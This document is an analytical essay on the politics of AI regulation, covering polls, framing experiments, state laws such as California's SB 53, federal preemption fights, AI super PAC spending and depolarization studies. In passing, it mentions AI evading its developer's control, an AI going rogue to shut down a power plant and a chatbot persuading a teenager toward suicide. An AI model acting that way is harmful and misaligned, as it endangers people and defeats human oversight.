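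The samples behind these comparisons are small. Two candidate parties, three positions, three groups of states and two groups of voters make 36 combinations, or about 170 people in each if the sample divided evenly. That gives a margin of error of about 10 points on the difference between "more likely" and "less likely". Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people's reports of how they would change their vote deserve skepticism. They conclude that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians, which is hard to reconcile with their finding about Republicans in Democratic states.

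Economic conflict often divides parties internally. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, compares AI with free trade, which also promised lower prices and new jobs while displacing some workers. In the 2016 presidential campaign, both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump attacked trade deals that leaders of their own parties had supported.

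### Attaching a party to AI

Toscano and Stone tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes what people think of the candidate. To measure the effect of a party cue, researchers instead have to test whether a party's name changes what people think of a policy, as Geoffrey Cohen did with welfare.

Pollsters sometimes add party cues without testing their effect. In December 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked whether Democratic leaders such as Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries should work hard to block "Republicans' policy" on preemption. A Democrat who agrees might object to preemption, or might just want Schumer to fight Republicans. The group could have measured the cue's effect by asking half of its sample the same question without the party names.

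DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether calling a chatbot politically biased makes it less persuasive. In a preregistered experiment, 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic policy misconception they held with ChatGPT over three rounds. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. ChatGPT changed their minds 28% less than it did in a neutral control group. It kept most of its influence, but the experiment shows that politicians can weaken people's trust in an AI system by linking it to the opposing party. Warnings about AI might also become less persuasive if people came to see the researchers who give them as partisans.

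Party leaders may influence their supporters most when they say something unexpected. In an American experiment on immigration, people heard speeches for and against immigrants by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, or the same words read by an actor. The leader's identity increased a speech's effect only when he gave his own party's supporters a message they didn't expect. If opinion on AI works the same way, Trump could move Republicans more by demanding strict safety rules than by repeating his support for rapid development.

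Another experiment concerns the identities people have in mind when they think about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered to run from August to November 2026, the researchers planned to ask participants to reflect on an aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 among four organizations working on different effects of AI. Dividing a fixed sum makes participants choose between concerns, which Hoes and Gilardi's ratings did not.

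Since the November 2026 midterm elections, pollsters have kept tying AI to politicians and companies. Between November 27 and 30, The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,633 US citizens and asked which party would better handle inflation, immigration, civil rights and health care, but not AI. The questions closest to AI were about selling the technology to China, Trump's involvement in reinstating Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, and whether Democrats should investigate Huang. Questions like the last two are likely to produce wide partisan gaps, even among people who agree about how dangerous AI is.

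## How does framing affect which AI laws pass?

Large majorities in both parties say in polls that they want stricter rules for AI, but Congress had not passed a general AI law by the November 2026 elections. A popular frame can help a proposal become law, but so can money, party control and a well-timed scandal, and it is often hard to tell which mattered.

### Why popular policies stall

Governments often don't do what most people want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Changes that a narrow majority supported became policy about 30% of the time, and changes with 80% support did so only about 43% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and organized interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no effect on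 policy.

Critics disputed that last finding. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien showed in 2017 that affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, and that the affluent won only 53% of the disagreements. Whether or not the rich control policy, most AI proposals with 60% to 80% support will fail if they fare like other popular proposals.

State governments show a similar pattern. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, compared public support for 39 policies with what each state had done. States were more likely to adopt a policy when more people wanted it, but their policies matched the majority's view only half the time. Both findings can be true if legislators wait for much more than 50% support before they act. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time, compared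 with the 50% expected by chance.

Organized groups have an advantage when few people follow an issue. Suppose a rule would cost one AI company $50 million a year and benefit 100 million people by $1 each. The benefits are twice the costs, but the company will hire lobbyists and hardly anyone will write to Congress over a dollar. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls bargaining under these conditions "quiet politics" and writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2012, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*).

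When news coverage draws public attention to an issue, framing matters more because companies have to persuade voters as well as officials. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) gives the example of a Swiss referendum on an inheritance tax. Business associations said the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms, and journalists repeated the claim, which helped turn voters against the tax. This tactic doesn't always work. Swiss business lost referendums on immigration and executive pay even when it was united.

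Anthropic funds supporters of AI regulation, while OpenAI's president funds its opponents. Culpepper argues that when companies disagree in public, governments can play them off against one another, which gives lawmakers more room to act than they would have against a united industry.

In early 2026 AI was still mostly a low-profile issue in national politics. Feiner reports in *AI backlash is coming for elections* that more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling firm Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down. But AI was not near the top when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Feiner that pollsters had never seen an issue rise faster.

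Many officials share the public's concerns. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the partisan gap narrowed from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties mostly agreed about what AI would do but disagreed more about policy. Fifty-two percent of all the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which makes them more likely to depend on whoever brings them information.

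### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied what happens when lawmakers turn shared concerns into a bill. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also examined the hearings, debates and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

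The survey found broad agreement on general questions. About 65% of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). The parties disagreed much more about the government's role. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer formal regulation (about 67% versus 38%) and about 31 points more likely to support building up the government's expertise in AI.

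Opinion also depended on what the AI was for:

| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Police work | 51% | 18% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

These results come from only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The 6-point gap on social and ethical risks therefore has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the survey can't show that the parties agreed. The gaps on police and weapons are large enough to be convincing.

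The laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied had very different receptions:

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, and get consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Some Republicans opposed |
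| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Bipartisan |

Idaho's law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill would have required proof that it was not. One Republican representative denied that the problem existed. The state's association of criminal defense lawyers also objected, because the software could replace cash bail, which the association considered more unfair.

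The sponsor, Republican Representative Chaney, then argued instead that the main problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, Chaney offered to amend it, and lawmakers removed the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. Both chambers then passed it unanimously.

The new frame probably helped, but lawmakers also had less to object to because the hardest requirement was gone. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the bill. Its members lose business when software leads judges to release defendants without bail, so they had a financial reason to support restrictions under either frame.

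In Illinois the change went the other way. The 2019 bill required only notice and consent, and passed its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, legislators added a requirement to report applicants' race. Representative Wheeler, a Republican supporter, called this "dipping our toe in the water", but other Republicans saw it as a burden on small businesses. The framing shifted from privacy to racial bias at the same time as the requirements grew, so it is impossible to tell from the votes which change lost the bill Republican support.

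Colorado offers a closer comparison, because some Republicans who opposed the insurance bill in 2021 supported the facial recognition bill a year later. Ten insurance associations testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Six academics supported the facial recognition restrictions, and even the association of police chiefs wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed the restrictions, one from a security trade group and one from Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software.

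The two Colorado bills also regulated different groups. The first affected private insurers, while the second limited what the government could buy, a limit that a conservative might support out of distrust of the state.

### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers, meaning features of a debate that can make legislators divide along party lines:

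| Partisan trigger | Agreement more likely | Division more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Privacy, secrecy or a new technical danger | Racial bias and other old disputes |
| Policy tool | Notice, consent or disclosure | Stronger oversight or reporting duties |
| People taking part | Academics, or industries that AI threatens | Businesses that use AI facing civil rights groups |
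| Policy subsystem | Government use of technology | Insurance, labor or crime |

A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups, experts and familiar arguments that surrounds a subject such as insurance. AI can fit into many subsystems, and Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the one where a proposal has the best chance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, so legislators did not debate it only as a crime bill. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over software used in the state's Medicaid decisions. The story interested legislators who had been skeptical of the bill, because it framed the problem as how the government uses technology in general.

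An advocate who shops for a subsystem tries to change what kind of issue people think AI is. This differs from what political scientists call venue shopping, which is choosing a friendlier committee or court.

Agreement reached this way may not last. Jacobson and colleagues call some of it "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure law as a first step, while Republicans accept it to avoid anything stronger. A Democratic representative in Illinois similarly objected that notice alone could give employers cover to use AI without preventing discrimination.

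The study has weaknesses besides its 2% response rate. It covers only bills that became law, which probably makes partisan conflict look rarer than it is. If legislators considered ten bills that divided the parties and ten that didn't, and passed two of the first kind and eight of the second, half of the bills considered would be divisive but only a fifth of those enacted. The laws also date from before ChatGPT, and none concerned AI escaping human control. Jacobson and colleagues think that lobbying has since become better coordinated and that the period of easy agreement is ending.

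### The fight over preemption

Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 changed how the federal government talked about AI. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and issued one about American leadership. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", and the government later renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Party control explains most of this shift, since the framing changed when the administration did.

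Supporters of federal preemption argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow innovation, and that slower American companies would lose the race with China. Opponents talked about protecting children, artists, workers and the states' right to govern themselves.

The ten-year moratorium on state AI rules initially drew little public attention. It was a short provision in a huge tax and spending bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said afterward that she had not known about the provision and would have voted against the bill because of it.

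The Senate debate was much more contentious. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children and artists, then abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The frames about children and artists plausibly helped Blackburn leave a deal her party's leaders wanted. Governors and attorneys general also had reason to protect their own power, however they described the issue. Based on party control, the moratorium should have survived, since Republicans held the presidency and both chambers.

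Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and failed again. In December 2025 Trump signed the executive order that told his administration to sue states over their AI laws. According to Toscano and Stone, the order also told his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The proposal was to leave alone state laws on child safety and state decisions about data center infrastructure. Preemption would have been hardest to defend in public on these two subjects, so the opponents' frames seem to have shaped the order's limits even though they couldn't stop it.

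In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would also make existing federal AI programs permanent in law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". In about a year, supporters of preemption had reduced the period they sought from ten years to five to three, but none of their proposals had become law.

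*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that by September lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. Although some people were warning of a threat to humanity's existence, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only plausible action before the elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on the electricity costs of AI.

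### Children and jobs

Congress had already acted on a narrow harm with clear victims when it passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The law requires platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI deepfakes. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Teenage victims had campaigned for the law, which gave it a sympathetic frame, and Melania Trump's support gave Republicans a strong party cue. The law also imposed few requirements on companies that build AI models.

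Framing AI as a threat to jobs has produced much less federal law than framing it as a threat to children. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. That difference in support is too small to explain the difference in legislation.

Laws about AI's effect on jobs may be harder to pass because people disagree about the remedies. Hatz and colleagues found that 76% of local officials supported retraining, but 58% opposed a universal basic income. Restrictions on how businesses automate work also raise a familiar dispute between labor and employers, which Jacobson and colleagues would expect to split the political parties.

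### How the catastrophe frame became state law

State lawmakers have passed laws about catastrophic risk only after weakening them. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and would have exposed the developers to lawsuits over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after opposition from technology companies and some prominent Democrats. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were.

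Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, also sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, including incidents where a model evades its developer's control.

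The legislature, the governor, the sponsor and the danger were nearly the same in both years, so party control and the catastrophe frame can't explain why SB 53 became law and the other bill didn't. The biggest change was the policy tool, though SB 53 also had support from Anthropic and an expert report. This fits what Jacobson and colleagues found in earlier state laws, where academics and disclosure requirements helped bills pass.

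New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Democrats controlled both states, which probably explains why these laws passed there first. Voters elsewhere might support them too. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 69% thought a company should pay major penalties if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% thought so if its chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide.

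### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by year-end. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later.

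An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, this did not change the legal definition of AI, so it did not change whom the law covers. Safety advocates had used "superintelligence" for a future system that might escape human control, but the administration now applies almost the same word to ordinary chatbots. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects the public. It could make AI sound more impressive, or make warnings about superintelligence harder to understand.

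Trump's reasons for changing course are unclear. Public alarm was high that month, most Americans distrusted AI executives, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The companies also had reason to prefer promises they had helped write to a new law. Safety warnings probably explain why the accord covered internal controls and audits, not only faster construction. They don't explain why it was voluntary, which suited both the companies and an administration opposed to heavy regulation.

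Quiet politics could return at the next stage. The signing was front-page news, but far fewer people will follow decisions about what counts as an adequate internal control.

### What the campaign money paid for

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The Leading the Future network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and federal preemption, while Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

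The biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

That result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because its opponents spent nearly twice as much and the winner and loser held similar positions on AI. For the same reasons, it is weak evidence about whether voters prefer light regulation. The race's effect on other politicians could matter more. A legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that decision would not appear in any voting record.

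*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on Bores's race. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, which is a reasonable way to gain access to future members of Congress but unlikely to change who wins.

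The ads seldom tried to persuade voters about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA". Groups funded by Public First also supported or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

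Both networks used party cues to elect candidates who agreed with them on AI, without trying to win voters over on the issue. Crypto companies used a similar strategy in 2024. This may keep AI from becoming a partisan issue for a while, since voters never learn that it is part of the contest. But candidates who win this way have no mandate from voters on AI, and they may owe their victory to donors who care mainly about AI.

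The optimist narrative was largely missing from the campaigns that its richest supporters paid for. They probably concluded that it would not win votes.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centers. On November 3 they sided against the industry in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballot measures avoid most of the obstacles that stop popular policies in a legislature.

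Opponents of data centers talked mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident can see a construction site or a higher bill without trusting any forecast about AI. This made the frame easy to believe, but the events behind it were real, and people might have opposed a noisy factory on the same land for the same reasons. The measures also came from places where opposition was already strong enough to force a vote, so the 40 wins don't show that voters everywhere would vote the same way. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, a ban fell short of a majority when the alternative was a regulated data center.

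Politicians from both parties have opposed large data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks these projects, found that 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats, according to Feiner. The group estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by March 2025, and about $98 billion more in the next three months.

### The new Congress

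Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In the South Carolina Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The nickname may have helped Andrews, but the national swing to Democrats better explains most of the results. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them. If opposition to AI companies had decided these races, Republicans backed by the safety network should have done noticeably better than those backed by its rival.

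Democratic control makes preemption without strong federal rules less likely, but Trump can still veto strong rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so a bill that Trump opposes needs many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes this obstacle as a chance to pass light regulation. Supporters of stronger laws could instead conclude that they need bills Trump would find embarrassing to veto, such as protections for children.

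### Britain and the European Union

A framing of AI risk can become prominent and still lead to little legislation, as it did in Britain. The British government hosted the 2023 summit that put catastrophic risk at the center of international discussion. But in a white paper the same year, it chose to leave AI to existing regulators, and Britain still has no general AI law.

The European Union passed what Hatz and colleagues call the world's most comprehensive AI legislation with a much less dramatic frame. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, as a product safety law with stricter rules for riskier uses. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from parties of the left and right.

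The Commission, like American supporters of preemption, argued that different local laws would make it hard for companies to operate. It used this argument to justify one strict law for every member state, while the American supporters used it to block state laws before any federal replacement existed. The frame was almost the same, but the Commission is responsible for proposing common rules for the European market and had already regulated many other products that way. In November 2025, as worries about Europe's competitiveness grew, it proposed delaying some of the strictest parts of the act.

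## Can AI risk be discussed in ways that divide people less?

Reducing disagreement may not reduce hostility, or the reverse. Democrats and Republicans mostly share the same worries about AI, while AI executives and safety advocates accuse one another of bad faith even when they support the same tests and audits. Most depolarization research is about hostility, and a message that makes rivals like each other more may not change their views of a bill.

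Campaigners and researchers have proposed many remedies but tested only some of them on AI:

| Proposal | Tested on AI? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Define AI as a pattern-finding process that people run | Yes, in the US | Beliefs about bias and human involvement |
| Blame billionaires or dependence on foreign technology | Partly, in the UK | Views of rival parties' supporters |
| Present both sides | Yes, in three countries | Demand for regulation, willingness to sign petitions |
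| Correct false beliefs about the other party | No, only on politics in general | Hostility, support for undemocratic practices |
| Use messengers from the audience's own side | No, but on climate change | Beliefs |
| Set up joint projects between rival camps | No | Nothing yet |
| Tell a "third way" story between optimism and doom | No | Nothing yet |

Bristow and his co-authors suggested the joint projects in their paper on the false binary. Helena's *Charting a Third Way for AI* makes the last proposal. It rejects both the accelerationists' confidence and an exclusive focus on danger, but it also calls part of the accelerationists' case "delusional", so it probably won't persuade many of them.

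### Changing the definition of AI

The most detailed attempt to change how Americans think about AI is the nonprofit FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026). The institute ran three online experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned each person to read one short message for at least 30 seconds or to read nothing.

The institute tested 32 messages. Some defined AI, and others compared it to an echo or an amplifier of society's biases. Others appealed to fairness, rights or justice, or argued that the wealthy had rigged the system. Participants then answered questions about bias, policy, priorities, society's ability to fix the problem, and common misconceptions about AI.

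| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| People work on every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

These are small changes. If people who read nothing scored 60 out of 100 on the last belief, a 6.5% rise would be about 4 points. The 1.8% rise could easily be due to chance. With 32 messages and five sets of questions, the institute could have made 160 comparisons, and about eight would look significant even if no message worked. It published the results that supported its advice, so it is hard to judge how many others failed.

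The FrameWorks Institute also asked about specific policies, such as letting people sue AI companies and creating a federal regulator, but it reported no effects on support for them. It also did not report results by party, although about 40% of participants were Republicans or leaned Republican. The experiments therefore provide modest evidence that a message can correct a misconception, but they don't show that it narrows a partisan gap.

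Some of these messages might widen the partisan gap. Many stressed harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and racial bias is one of the partisan triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified. Idaho's bill on pretrial software won unanimous support only after its sponsor stopped talking about bias and talked about transparency instead. If a message raised support for a law by 10 points among Democrats and lowered it by 2 among Republicans, average support in the institute's sample would rise by about 4 points, but the gap between the parties would widen by 12.

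In August the FrameWorks Institute turned its advice into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which covers subjects from housing to education. The experiments didn't measure whether following this advice builds support across parties.

### Billionaires, America and China

British researchers did look at rival parties. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025. Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, gives that figure as the sample, while the summary in *UK Compass*, the online version, gives 2,774 because the analysis gave no weight to people who declined to state their ethnicity or education.

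One question asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second:

| Party people intended to vote for | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

Stone calls this the only frame tested that bridges the divide between the Greens, on the left, and Reform UK, on the populist right. It wins a majority of both, but they are 35 points apart. Everyone answered the same question, so the result shows what people already thought about billionaires, not what happens when a campaigner uses the frame.

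The question as Stone quotes it doesn't mention AI either. The *UK AI Compass*, a shorter version of the study from its publisher, Diffusion, describes the question as being about "the US tech billionaires behind AI" and puts Labour at 73% instead of 62%. If Stone's wording is right, a voter angry about property tycoons would have given the same answer.

AI regulation in Britain may not need reframing to win support from both left and right. NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, reported in 2025 that people on the left and right were equally likely to support it. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a bill could attract both Reform and Green voters.

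The *UK Compass* survey also included a real framing experiment, and it produced a more convincing bridge. A computer split participants into three groups and asked how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI. One group got the plain question, another was asked about doing so "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the last about doing so "before China does". These are the shares who answered "extremely" or "very" important:

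| Version | Green | Reform UK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 37% | 53% | 16 points |
| Instead of relying on the US | 57% | 57% | None |
| Before China does | 34% | 69% | 35 points |

The 16-point gap between Green and Reform supporters disappeared when the question mentioned America and doubled when it mentioned China. Each version probably reached only about 150 Green and 210 Reform supporters, so the drop to zero has a margin of error of around 15 points, and more after weighting. The result also may not apply to regulation, because the question was about building AI, and someone can want a British AI industry without wanting strict rules for it.

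This way of reducing division wouldn't work in the United States, where the obvious foreign rival is China and Trump's voters are especially keen to stay ahead of it.

Stone's team also played five recorded messages to the whole sample and asked people to move a dial from 0 to 100 as they listened. A message about innovation and growth, the closest to the optimist narrative, scored highest in the first ten seconds, at 62.5. People were more divided when they gave a considered rating afterward. Ratings from the group Stone calls Market Optimists rose from 65 to 75, while those from the Alarmed Populists, who are nearly all worried about AI, fell from 64 to 61. Green voters rated the message 59.

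A message about preventing runaway risks, the closest to the doom narrative, had the lowest rating both at the start (53.9) and at the end (66.1). But most groups rated it much higher on reflection, and the Alarmed Populists gave it 77.

Framing can divide people who agree on the substance of a message. One message about protecting workers opened with a patriotic appeal to British workers. In two of the focus groups that Stone ran in April 2026, five of nine participants rejected that opening, though people broadly agreed that workers needed protection. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the substance but replacing the patriotic appeal with a mention of people in call centers, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

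### Making opponents less hostile

Political scientists have tested ways to reduce polarization on a much larger scale, though not on AI. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 short treatments, chosen from 252 submitted by academics and practitioners, on 32,059 Americans. According to the working paper, *Megastudy identifying successful interventions to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes*, 23 of the 25 reduced hostility toward the other party. Showing participants relatable, sympathetic people with different political beliefs was among the most effective approaches.

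Voelkel and colleagues found that correcting false beliefs about the other side was among the strongest ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. In a 2022 study, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues told Americans how few of their opponents actually supported political violence. This reduced participants' own support for violence for about a month.

Treatments that reduce partisan hostility may weaken commitment to democratic principles, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Reducing Partisan Hostility Can Be Surprisingly Simple*, which describes the megastudy.

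Most of the gains in reducing partisan hostility are also small and brief. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 studies and found that the average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, an effect that decayed within two weeks. Someone who rated the other party at 20 would rate it at about 25, then drift back. Combining or repeating treatments did not produce much larger or longer-lasting effects. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports the researchers' view that genuine dialogue works best but is hard to scale up, and that political leaders need to behave differently.

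Chatbots might make dialogue cheaper to run. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, report that simulated contact with the other side made people less hostile. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans had short conversations with chatbots that posed as Democrats or Republicans and agreed or disagreed with them. Hostility fell when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant or one from the participant's own party disagreed.

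An opponent who agreed and an ally who disagreed affected polarization differently. In the experiment, an ally who disagreed reduced it mainly by making people cooler toward their own side. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth toward her own party and her warmth toward the other. If she rates them 80 and 20, the gap is 60. An opponent who agrees with her might raise the 20 to 26, while an ally who disagrees might lower the 80 to 74. Both reduce the gap to 54, but only the first makes her like her opponents more.

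People's own positions on the issues hardly changed, but they came to see the two parties as less far apart. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus found that people who believed the parties were far apart followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument. If a conversation makes the parties seem closer, people may pay more attention to arguments about an AI bill, though nobody seems to have tested this.

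### Both sides, or someone from your side

Presenting both sides may not make people less divided, though advocates sometimes hope it will calm them down. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion research found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they only mentioned them. But a more persuasive message may still leave people as divided as before. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the balanced speech increased demand for intervention. It also made polarization look lower, but largely because fewer people were willing to sign anything.

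Correcting people's false beliefs about the other party looks promising for AI because large majorities of both parties put protecting the public ahead of innovation, as the Fox News poll found. A campaign could tell each party that the other shares this priority. This would help only if people currently underestimate how much they agree, and no poll seems to have measured this.

Better evidence supports using messengers from the audience's own side. In a field experiment published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts. The videos, which featured speakers conservatives were likely to trust, raised Republicans' understanding of climate change by several percentage points.

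It is hard to find someone whom people trust on AI across party lines. Nobody in Stone's five focus groups could name a person they trusted on the subject. One participant complained that there was "no Brian Cox for AI", referring to the physicist who presents science programs on British television. Elon Musk is well known, but opinion of him is split by party, with 44% of Reform voters viewing him favorably, compared with 3% of Green voters.

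A campaigner could also appeal to a different part of the audience's identity, such as their job instead of their culture. The trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is meant to test that approach, but it planned to recruit only 600 to 800 people, too few to reliably detect a difference between identity groups smaller than about half a standard deviation. Worrying messages about AI have so far changed support for government action by much less than that, so a null result would be only weak evidence that the approach doesn't work.

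### Leaving out the main fear

A frame can reduce conflict by leaving out what people disagree about. The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling people that AI finds patterns in data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In its interviews, people who had expected AI to take over the world seemed reassured. The institute counts this as a success because it let them focus on things people can control.

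But the reassurance doesn't address Yudkowsky's argument for extinction risk, which is about what a very capable system would do in pursuit of its goals, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program has no awareness and still beats every human player. Someone who accepts the institute's definition may conclude that it removes the danger, when it only corrects a common misunderstanding.

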